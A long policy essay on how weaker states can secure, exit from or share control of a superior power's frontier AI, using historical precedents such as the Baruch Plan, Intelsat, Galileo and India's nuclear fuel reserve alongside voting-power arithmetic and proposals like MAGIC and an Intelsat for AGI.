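Negotiators and commentators have discussed five kinds of guarantee. Consultation is the easiest to get. The EU and the United States have been planning a regular dialogue on frontier models and chip supplies, which may well prevent some blunders but would not be binding.

Exemptions for allies are more valuable and more dangerous. An ally on the list can work in peace for as long as the superior power keeps it there. Unlike other states, it also has something to lose by annoying that power. Key reports that *Europe 2031*, an essay by a group of European researchers, predicts that countries will get access in tiers according to how close they are to Washington, with Britain near the top. The *Economist* compares this to America keeping the F-22 fighter for itself and selling its allies the F-35. A place in a high tier is a special advantage, but in Hohfeld's terms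 it is a privilege rather than a claim.

Washington has given the United Arab Emirates (UAE) its strongest promise of access to American chips. The Trump administration promised that access would continue as long as the UAE kept to agreed security terms, and in the spring of 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez thinks that breaking such a public commitment without good reason would do Washington some harm. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that in November Commerce issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE unless only preapproved organisations are involved. This may not break the promise, since approved buyers keep their supply, but the promise has always depended on whom Washington chooses to approve.

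The same rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the 2025 tiers. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies companies based in China and some other countries with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Because the threshold is published, an operator in Jakarta can work out for itself whether it is affected, which is a great improvement on a confidential letter.

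It also shows the limits of criteria that the superior power writes alone. Commerce put the rule into effect two months before the deadline for comments. It added a licence requirement for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, saying that buyers there might pass them on. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the department may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. Commerce had earlier told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, but it has now reversed that position. Criteria bind a government much less if it can also decide what they mean, so they need an outside reviewer even on Lovett's account.

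Remedies would make cut-offs more expensive. Most contracts for AI services do not deal adequately with a government ordering a model withdrawn, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the law firm Spencer Fane's advice to companies. Better contracts would help customers recover money from the AI company, but the company has no choice about the order, so a useful remedy would have to come from the government that gave it. That government could, for example, deposit money with a neutral bank in advance, and an arbitrator would award it to a state that lost access without good grounds. As with the Peruvian hospitals, the sum would have to exceed what the superior power hoped to gain from the cut-off.

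Locally held weights are the only guarantee on the list that would still work if the supplier decided to end access entirely. They also require the most trust from the supplier, and how well they protect the holder depends on its other equipment. As Chavez says of European cloud services, even a locally owned system may run on American chips and software and need American updates. Some researchers want to build locks into chips to restrain a superior power, but that power could use the same kind of lock to switch off a model held by another state.

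| Guarantee | Kind of access | Does it hold if the supplier's wishes change? | Can others enforce it? | Can a weaker state invoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Permission | No | No | Partly |
| Exemption for allies | Permission | No | No | No |
| Damages | Claim | Only if they exceed the gain from a cut-off | Yes, if the money is already in neutral hands | Yes |
| Published criteria with outside review | Immunity from withdrawal on other grounds | Until the supplier changes or defies the law | Partly | Yes |
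| Locally held weights | Possession | Yes, for that copy | No need | No need |

A treaty could strengthen the criteria by requiring several years' notice before anyone could change them, and by giving the reviewers a means of enforcing their rulings, such as the deposited money or a model bank. With those additions, guaranteed access would meet Lovett's standard and go a good way towards meeting Pettit's, as long as other states helped write the criteria. Chavez's version would not go that far. He would limit the guarantees to allies and trusted partners that keep reciprocal security commitments, so Peru would have to be one of these to receive a guarantee. Unless someone else decided which states were trustworthy, the superior power could end a guarantee by no longer treating a state as a trusted partner.

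### Whether secure access ends dependence

A state with perfectly secure access to the superior power's AI would still depend on it, but would not necessarily be dominated. People in a city depend completely on the water company, but the company does not dominate them if the law forbids it from cutting them off at will and regulators set its prices.

A guarantee of water works well because water is always the same, but a supplier could keep a promise of AI access by providing last year's model. This matters a good deal in cybersecurity, since an attacker with the newer version may find a flaw that the defender's older version missed. A serious guarantee would therefore promise the same version, at the same time and price, as the supplier's commercial customers get. It could hardly cover the models that a superior power keeps for its intelligence services, so secure access does little to reduce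 other states' exposure to those models.

Guaranteed access may even increase a state's exposure to surveillance. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI, distinguish between a central state's ability to cut others off from a network and its ability to watch what passes through it. Guaranteed access removes the first ability but not the second, and a ministry that never fears a cut-off will send more of its business through foreign servers. American law can compel companies to hand over data that they hold abroad, sometimes in secret. Chavez proposes that in ordinary criminal investigations, Washington ask a foreign government directly for that government's data, with notice and a chance to object. He accepts that this would not work for intelligence gathering. Encryption protects data in storage, but a model generally has to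 process a question in unencrypted form, and the technology for hiding the question from the computer's owner is not yet complete.

A guarantee of reliable supply also gives a government less reason to train its own engineers, build data centres or keep a second supplier, so it has more to lose if the guarantee fails. The countries that abstained on the fuel bank feared this, and India's promise to buy only American uranium had the same effect at its Tarapur nuclear power station. The station stayed open in the 1980s because France could also make the fuel.

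India seems to have drawn that lesson. When it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it obtained American support for an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover interruptions over the lifetime of its reactors, rather than relying on another promise of supply. The Americans also agreed that, if supplies failed, the two governments would call together other suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

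## Credible exit

With its own fuel reserve, India could manage without its American supplier for a while. Most governments that use American AI are free to leave their supplier but would find it very hard. Peru's health ministry, for example, can legally cancel its contract with an American developer, but that right would be only formal if its hospitals could no longer read scans or schedule operations without the model.

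A state has a credible exit if it could leave its AI supplier without a crippling loss and the supplier knows this. The supplier's knowledge matters because a threat to leave can work without anyone leaving. On Lovett's account, the less a state would lose by leaving, the less dependent it is. But what the state believes it would lose also matters. Until it tests an alternative, a ministry that wrongly thinks no other model could run its hospitals will behave as timidly as one that is right.

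### Power through trade

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explained how a country can turn trade into power over its partners. Both sides usually gain from trade, but one may lose far more than the other if it stops, and the side that would lose less can use the threat of stopping it as leverage. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Few economists noticed the book at the time, as the economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in 2026, but its ideas are now central to geoeconomics.

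Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Germany also paid high prices for crops that Bulgaria would have struggled to sell elsewhere, which gave Bulgarian exporters a reason to oppose any quarrel with Berlin. An AI company that offers a government two free years of its best model creates a similar lobby, whatever its motives, because hospital managers and bankers who come to rely on the model will fear losing it.

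A country's power to pressure others by threatening to disrupt trade does not depend on its size alone. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes an attempt by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang to measure this power. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. AI may be adding to American influence, because few others can supply it.

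Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) criticises his younger self for describing dependence without asking how countries escape it. It points out that a small country usually pays much more attention to an unequal relationship than the large one does, and may therefore work harder to loosen it. Peru could assign a whole ministry to finding a substitute for American AI, while hardly anyone in Washington would work full time to prevent it. But the large country's inattention can also hurt the small one, because a government that isn't thinking about Peru may cut it off by accident, as Washington did to most of the world in June 2026.

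### What a cut-off costs each side

Suppose access to the superior power's AI is worth 100 a year to Peru, in invented units. Peru could fall back on an open-weight model worth 80 a year, but rewriting software and retraining staff would cost a one-time 30. If the superior power cut it off, Peru would lose 20 in value and 30 in switching costs, a total of 50 in the first year. The superior power would lose 5 in sales.

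The superior power could use this difference to make Peru drop a tax on foreign technology firms that raises 40 a year. In the first year, Peru would lose less by giving in (40) than by refusing (50). Over two years it would lose less by refusing, because giving up the tax would cost 80 and the cut-off 70. The threat therefore works best against a government that cannot accept a bad year, for example because it faces an election.

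Now suppose Peru and nine similar countries share a fallback. Together they can afford a better model, worth 90 a year to each, and they rehearse the switch so often that switching costs each only 5. A cut-off would then cost Peru 15 in the first year, and Peru could keep its tax.

| Situation | Peru's loss in the first year | Superior power's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Peru has no fallback | 100 | 5 |
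| Peru has its own fallback | 50 | 5 |
| Ten countries share a better fallback | 15 | 5 |
| All ten leave when one is cut off | 15 | 50 |

If all ten countries promised to leave together, the superior power would lose 50 by cutting off Peru, more than it could gain from the end of the tax in a year. But by leaving, the other nine would lose 15 each, or 135 in total, to save Peru from losing 40. They might keep their promise if each expected to be the next target, but Peru could not count on it. The shared fallback protects Peru more reliably, because Peru can use it whether or not the other nine leave.

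The fallback costs money even in years without a cut-off. If the better one costs 60 a year more than the old one, Peru would be foolish to buy it alone, since it reduces the loss from a cut-off by only 35. Split ten ways, it costs each country 6 a year, which is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is above about 17 per cent a year. A finance minister would probably say the risk is lower and refuse to pay. Republicans can answer that the fallback also helps in years without a cut-off, because Peru's ministers can tax foreign firms or criticise the superior power with less fear.

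### Leaving and complaining

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when an organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit can weaken voice. When public schools decline, for example, the parents who care most about education and can afford private schools move their children there, and the remaining parents lose their most effective campaigners.

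Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, reminds republicans that Hirschman also held the opposite view, that complaints work best when the person complaining could leave. An abused wife, for example, can speak up more safely if she can get a divorce and support herself. Taylor says that exit restrains the powerful only if the law allows it, the weaker party has the means to leave, and the stronger party loses something when they do. He borrows Adam Smith's point that a tradesman with a hundred customers does not depend entirely on any one of them. In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), he urged republicans to celebrate competitive markets, not merely put up with them.

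Peru's exit meets the legal requirement and perhaps, with help, the financial one. It largely fails the requirement that leaving hurt the supplier, because Peru is a small customer. But a state that can leave without much loss still benefits even if its departure doesn't hurt the supplier, because the supplier can no longer control it by threatening to cut it off.

Hirschman's schools example suggests that exit would help rich countries first. If Germany and Japan built good fallbacks, they would have less reason to press the superior power for guarantees that covered everyone. Peru would still need the guarantees and would have lost its strongest allies. Taylor accepts that the most vulnerable people at first become less safe as leaving gets easier, because the better-off go, but he thinks they become safer once they can leave too. His solution is to make exit easier still, for instance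 with school vouchers that are worth more to poor families.

A similar scheme for states would give poor countries a cheap or free share of a pooled data centre. A government can tax its rich citizens to pay for vouchers, but no one can tax Germany to pay for Peru's computers. Taylor also relies on antitrust authorities to keep markets competitive, and no such authority exists between states. He wants free trade to weaken national monopolies, but this only works if rival suppliers exist and their governments let them export.

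Other republicans doubt that exit is enough even within a country. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues that the difficulty of finding a new job and the risk of unemployment keep workers in bad jobs, so they also need a right to contest decisions at work. Taylor replies that the officials who enforce such rights gain discretion they can abuse. An AI tribunal would have such discretion, though Taylor concedes that antitrust authorities do too. States would benefit from having both exit and a right to contest decisions, since a country that could survive a cut-off can bring a complaint without fearing that it will be cut off in retaliation.

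### Britain's bomb

A country's ability to manage alone can also persuade a stronger state to share. The *Economist* article in The Straits Times compares the June order with America's decision after the Second World War to stop helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme.

British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war until both countries chose to end it. But the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress had never heard of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act) in 1946, which prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

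In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapons designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. The United States and Britain signed an agreement that July. Britain's bomb was one reason for the change. Another was the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, after which Washington wanted scientific help from its allies. Still, the new law made Britain's own programme the condition for American help. France, which did not test a bomb until 1960, got no comparable agreement.

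Britain then became dependent again, relying on the United States for missiles. In 1960 it gave up its own missile, Blue Streak, and planned to buy the American Skybolt. President Kennedy's government cancelled Skybolt in 1962 and offered Polaris instead, and today British submarines carry American-built Trident missiles. A country that can do without a supplier can get better terms, but it may lose that ability by accepting them.

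Twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement. Britain also started with scientists who had helped build the American bomb, including William Penney, who led the British project. A country trying to win access to frontier models this way would need people with similar experience, and most of them work for the companies it wants to be independent of.

### Training a frontier model

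Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI. They expect a single large training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, the normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Researchers' pay makes up a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model.

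Older levels of AI ability quickly become cheaper to reach. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Better methods have roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. Matching the frontier of a year ago should therefore cost about 1/(2.4 × 2.8), or 15 per cent, of today's frontier run, and matching the frontier of two years ago about 2 per cent. If today's run costs $1 billion, these would cost roughly $150 million and $22 million.

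These sums are optimistic because they leave out salaries and failed experiments, and they apply only to a newcomer that already knows the leading companies' methods, which those companies increasingly keep secret. Even companies with strong researchers have trouble keeping up. Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has trained a model above California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They also report the view of Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, that the urge to build sovereign AI is a miscalibrated reflex that will leave countries on a "permanent periphery".

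Leicht is probably right if the aim is to catch up, but a country can resist a threat without matching the frontier. In the Peru example, a fallback worth 90 was enough.

### Running open-weight models at home

A country can get a fallback much more cheaply by running a model that someone else has already trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building enough capacity to run open-weight models for a state's government and essential services would cost tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million. Adapting such a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

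The best open-weight models are large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. Figures for large clusters imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so one such system would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A country would need several of these systems, and engineers to keep them running.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. A single figure can be misleading because the lag differs from task to task.

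The British and American testing institutes found a large gap in cyber attack ability between Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target machine, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models did so in about twenty of the 41 cases. It completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

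The comparison probably favors the closed models, which ran without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The score is also quite uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

Leaving may mean giving up more over time, even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. Suppose the value of the best model doubles every year and open-weight models are always six months behind. When the best model is worth 100, the best open-weight model is worth 71, a gap of 29. Two years later, they are worth 400 and 283, a gap of 117. The gap may keep growing for work such as finding security flaws, but it hardly matters for work such as transcribing a doctor's notes, where the value of a better model levels off.

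The supply of open-weight models also depends on the two leading states. China could stop its companies from publishing their next models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked Washington not to regulate publication itself. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

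Neither government could delete a copy of the weights that Peru already had. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies instead of relying on a website or hosting company, and to practise switching to them. They also recommend having at least two commercial suppliers, preferably one from each of the two leading countries. In June 2026 the White House similarly told its national security agencies to adopt models from diverse suppliers and keep control of the systems that run them.

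### What sovereign AI programmes still import

Many governments now spend money on "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. It concluded that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

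| Place | What it is building | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | The Falcon open-weight models and a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus | American chips, and American conditions that limit work with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic models and 2,200 megawatts of data centres, for over $100 billion | American technology and its rules |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
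| India | Models for Indian languages, used in health and education | Foreign chips and capital |
| Japan | Selected models and computers for emergencies | Global supply chains |
| Kenya | A data centre campus that runs on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |
| United Kingdom | Public supercomputers and an open-weight national model | American frontier models |

Spending heavily on AI does not end a state's reliance on imports. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and still needs American permission for its chips. Each of Europe's planned sites would have fewer than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2, an American data centre with about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster needs roughly thirty times as much.

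Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. They score a country from 0 to 1 on its control of data (*D*), computing (*C*), models (*M*) and the norms built into them (*N*), and add up the scores with weights *w* that reflect its priorities:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Singh and Sengupta's index can help a government decide where to spend next, but it could mislead the government about whether it can leave. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on data, models and norms but only 0.1 on computing. With equal weights its total is 0.7, which looks high, but the country could run only a small part of its services without foreign computers. The lowest score usually matters most for exit. Singh and Sengupta recognise part of this problem, since in their model a country with little computing power finds it harder to control its AI models.

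Almost every country scores lowest on chips, but a chip embargo takes time to hurt. A ban on new sales does not stop the chips a country already owns from working, unless the supplier has built in a way to disable them. Those chips might run for about five years before failures and rising demand become a serious problem. A country that bought spare chips in advance would have something like India's fuel reserve.

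### Pooling and Galileo

Countries that cannot afford good alternatives alone can share them. European Union countries already pay jointly for supercomputers. In 2026 India got a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips, which gave it more capacity but left it dependent on two foreign governments. The *Economist* urges Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to combine their efforts instead of duplicating them.

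Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the most useful precedent. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its own system, GPS, less accurate. In 1996 President Clinton promised that the signal would stay free to users worldwide and that the degradation would end within ten years, which it did in May 2000. But Washington could still deny the service in a crisis, and in March 2002 EU transport ministers approved funding to develop Galileo over the Pentagon's objections.

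Europe had good reasons to trust the United States, which had been its ally for half a century and had just kept its promise about the GPS signal. The EU still spent billions on its own system, Galileo, partly because only a system it controlled would work whatever Washington decided. Russia and China did the same with GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI to cause similar duplication and think the credibility problem may be worse, because the models belong to private companies with duties to their shareholders.

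Galileo's planners hoped to have it working by 2008, but its first services began in December 2016. Satellites launched in the 1990s were still useful then, whereas an AI project delayed by eight years would produce an outdated system. A pool that stores and runs existing models could start much sooner than one that trains its own.

Switching between navigation systems is also unusually easy. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, and most phones now use several systems at once. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones kept working with the other systems and few people noticed. AI models are harder to swap because each responds differently to the same instructions, so a hospital has to test its software again whenever it changes models. Common technical standards would make switching easier, and a superior power that wanted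 others to feel free could support them.

A pool can also exclude its own members. Britain had paid more than £1 billion towards Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, when it voted to leave the EU. The EU then shut Britain out of the encrypted service meant for governments and armed forces. Britain considered building its own system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion but dropped the idea in 2020. Each member of an AI pool should therefore keep its own copy of the shared models, and the founding treaty should settle what a departing member may take with it.

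### Turning to the other superpower

A government that fears either the United States or China could buy AI from the other. During the Cold War, countries similarly turned from one superpower to the other. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt got Soviet money instead. It later came to depend on the Soviet Union for weapons as well.

Two competing suppliers are much better for Peru than one, because each has a reason to treat it well and Peru can use one's offer to bargain with the other. But the fifty top-ranked foundation models, the general models on which developers build other products, all come from the United States and China. Nineteenth-century labour campaigners complained that a worker could leave any particular employer but still had to work for one of them, and a country that can choose only between the United States and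 China has a similar complaint.

Suppliers can also make it harder to switch. The Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China as one condition of getting American chips. A government that signs such a deal gives up its best alternative in exchange for better access. To give other states a credible exit, a superior power would have to stop demanding such exclusivity, let other countries publish and share open-weight models, and keep selling chips without the means to disable them remotely. Some limits on cooperation may be reasonable, since Washington worries that its chips could reach the Chinese army, but a ban on transferring the chips would address that worry without forbidding a hospital to use a Chinese model.

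Turning to the other superpower works only while the two have similar AI capabilities. If one got far ahead, the other's models would become another fallback, worth perhaps 80 or much less. Countries would then most need the open-weight models and pooled computers, and would have the least time to build them.

### Still exposed after leaving

If other states can easily do without a power's AI, that power is no longer fully superior to them, even if it keeps its technical lead. A good fallback therefore ends dependence by removing part of the superiority. The fallback still works if the supplier's wishes change, and a country can use it without going to court. But being able to exit does not make a country less exposed to attack.

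The risk from foreign hackers is growing whether or not Peru buys anything. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Open-weight models can do much of the defensive work, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which flaws to fix first. Woodward and Rogoyski say this provides basic protection but not parity with attackers, who may have better models. They think a poor country would get more protection from spending on updates, passwords and monitoring than from training a model.

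Leaving could even make an attack more likely. While Peru's hospitals and banks run on the superior power's AI, an attack that shut them down would also take customers from that power's companies and might damage the companies' systems. Once Peru stops using that AI, the power has less to lose by attacking it.

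## Shared control of the leading AI systems

Under shared control, weaker states would help decide which models to train, who may use them and whether a government may use them against another country. A country that stops using a superior power's AI still has no say in these decisions, and a right to contest them only lets a state object when they break a rule.

Lovett's account of arbitrary power requires only that rules bind the powerful, whoever wrote them, so it does not require shared control of the leading AI systems. Pettit's account gives a reason for shared control, because the most direct way to control a power is to hold a share of it.

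Sharing control of an AI system involves its weights, the chips that run it, and votes in a joint body. Members vote on what the body should do, but anyone with the weights and enough chips to run them can act without its approval. So for each proposal it matters who holds the weights, chips and votes, and who could leave with a working system.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse.

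The Authority's plants would be in many countries. Baruch estimated that a state which seized one might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Other states would therefore have some warning, and he wanted to prevent any great power from vetoing punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

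The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: states would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then settle the controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was pointless without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

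The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, so the order of the steps may not have been the real obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes to control a technology that threatens everyone's existence can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

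An AI version of the Baruch Plan would lose most of the original's warning time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. A state that seized a data centre already running the model would not need to copy it.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way similar to the Baruch Plan. AGI roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Only one consortium in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make their cloud companies block any training run above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium, and would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. A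 data centre with 30,000 advanced chips can now do that much computing in about a day.

The weights and chips would be kept in one heavily guarded facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. The weights would be hard to steal over a network, but the host government could seize the building, as could a great power willing to use force against a small host. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of up to ten laboratories, which they think would be harder to secure.

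The early proposals for a consortium do not specify how members would vote. *Taking control* (2023), a later proposal, claims that the consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of powerful AI, but whether it would depends entirely on the missing voting rule. Weaker states would also lose the option of training advanced models themselves or buying them from a rival supplier. If one or two great powers controlled the votes, a weaker state such as Peru would be worse off than with two competing suppliers.

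### The arithmetic of Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a better guide to voting. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends it because the United States shared a strategic technology in which it had a commanding lead.

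Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent, but 61 per cent fits its other figures better. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes in total, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. An initial 61 per cent would then fall to 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, just above the 50.5 per cent that the agreement guaranteed the United States, whereas 60.1 per cent would fall to 49.9.

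The United States had 61 per cent of the votes, so it could win every ordinary ballot alone. Its allies' influence came from a rule that fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for ever.

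From 1973 new agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent. If six other members held 10 per cent each, the United States would need two partners to pass anything, because one would bring it to only half the votes. The six could outvote it only if they all united, because five of them would also have only half.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of such influence in 1954. Members join a coalition one by one in random order, and each member's voting power is the probability that its arrival turns the coalition into a majority. The leader's arrival does this if it comes after two to five of the six others, which happens in four cases out of seven. The leader therefore has about 57 per cent of the voting power with 40 per cent of the votes, and each of the others has about 7 per cent. But the leader's voting power has fallen from 100 per cent, and any two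 of the others can now give it a majority.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't always help the weaker members. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, the leader, with 40 per cent, needs three partners to pass it but can also block anything the others want. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can veto them alone. A rule like this protects Peru from a proposal to cut it off, but doesn't help Peru stop something the leader is already doing. A treaty therefore has to say what happens when no proposal gets enough votes.

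### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill sets out a tentative design that applies this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work out to one or more AI companies and ban frontier training outside the project.

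Votes would be allocated according to investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. All countries "in good standing" would share 10 per cent, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

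Four of the nine founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself. The founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so the rest of the world could not stop them if they all agreed. Germany or Japan would have a real share in control when they could find allies, but Peru would have almost none.

MacAskill also proposes dividing the weights and chips among the founding countries. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches.

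### Shares in a company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AI in private companies and letting the whole world buy their shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that property law, which already works, is more reliable than a new institution, and that rich and powerful people everywhere would defend a company they partly owned. In one version, investors from any one country may own up to, say, 20 per cent of a single American company.

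Bostrom allows for several classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. If the company issued 900,000 shares of the first class, 90,000 of the second and 10,000 of the third, and every share earned the same profit, the first class would earn 90 per cent of the profit and have under 8 per cent of the votes, while the third would earn 1 per cent and have about 85 per cent. He would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, but he suggests that the second and third classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

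Even with ordinary shares, Peru could buy influence only in proportion to its wealth. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, since a nationalised American project would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population. He is probably right that they are worse, but shareholders don't control the government of the company's home country. Under his model, Washington would promise not to seize the company but could still restrict what it sold. The June 2026 order would have cut off foreign shareholders along with everybody else.

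| Design | Who holds the weights? | Where are the chips? | Who has the votes? | Who could walk away with a working system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (bombs and plants) | The Authority, once controls worked | Plants in many countries | UN members, with no veto on punishment | A host country, after about a year |
| MAGIC | The consortium | One neutral site | Not settled | The host, or whoever seized the site |
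| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, in parts | Half in the United States | United States 52 per cent | Most easily the United States |
| Open global investment | The company | Ideally several countries | Shareholders, by class | The company or its home government |

### Where the servers stand

A share in a plant can be worth little if the plant is in another country, as Iran found in the 1980s. Under the Shah, Iran had lent about $1 billion towards a uranium enrichment plant in southern France owned by Eurodif, a company with several European partners. In return it got an indirect 10 per cent stake and a right to 10 per cent of the output. Relations broke down after the 1979 revolution, and when Iran asked for uranium, France refused to deliver any. France repaid the loan with interest under a 1991 settlement, and Iran kept its stake but never received the uranium.

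France may well have been right to refuse, given what Iran might have done with the fuel. But France made the decision, regardless of who owned the shares. Similarly, if an AI project's servers are in Virginia, American police can enter the building, and American law binds the engineers who work there.

MacAskill's proposal to encrypt the weights would help only partly. Encryption protects a stored copy, but chips generally need the decrypted weights to run a model. Once six founders had unlocked the model in an American data centre, the engineers there could try to copy it. The kill switches would be as open to tampering as any other lock on a chip.

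Urenco, which also enriches uranium, divides its plants better among its partners. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under a 1970 treaty, and each has a plant on its own territory. The three governments supervise the company through a committee whose decisions must be unanimous. A partner that left would gain little over the others, because each country would keep its own plant.

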